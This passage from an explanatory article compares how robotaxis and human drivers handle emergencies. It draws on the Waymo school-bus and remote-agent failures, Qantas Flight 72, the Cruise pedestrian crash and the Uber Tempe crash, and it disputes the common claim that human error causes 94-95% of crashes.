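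General intelligence was also present in several of the failures but did not prevent them, because an intelligent agent helps only if it has the information, the time and the authority to act. Waymo's remote agents could not answer in time. In Austin, an agent wrongly told a Waymo car that the school bus had no active signals. On Qantas Flight 72, an experienced captain was at the controls, but for almost two seconds his stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings recalls military accidents that followed from similar confusion about whether the pilot or the computer was in control.

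Part of a human driver's advantage comes from being able to get out and look, rather than from intelligence. After a bump, a driver can check under the car. A robotaxi with a camera under the floor could do some of this.

### How well people handle emergencies

Human drivers often misjudge emergencies too. In the October 2023 crash, the Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting a pedestrian who had stopped in plain view, and then fled. Fleeing may have been deliberate, but failing to brake looks like a failure of attention or judgment. The investigators Cruise hired concluded that most drivers in the robotaxi's position would also have hit her, although Koopman notes that the investigators expected at least some drivers to brake or swerve when the Nissan struck her. In Tempe, Uber's operator was watching a television show, and in Austin several human drivers passed the school bus along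 with the Waymo car.

The statistic people usually quote on this point is weaker evidence than these cases. Kendall says human error causes 95% or more of accidents. Cummings objects to NHTSA's similar figure of 94% because the agency itself explained that the driver's error was only the last event in a chain and not necessarily the cause of the crash. Bad lighting or poor road design may have come before it. The figure also covers all crashes, most of which are little evidence of how people respond once a strange situation has begun.

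People are slow to notice a hazard at night, so a computer that reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had a clear advantage in the nearly three seconds before the robotaxi's own. After the robotaxi's impact, the advantage would have gone to a human driver, since the same investigators expected an attentive one to stay put and find out what the car had hit. A robotaxi can do the same without a driver's general intelligence, as long as someone is available to look at the pictures.
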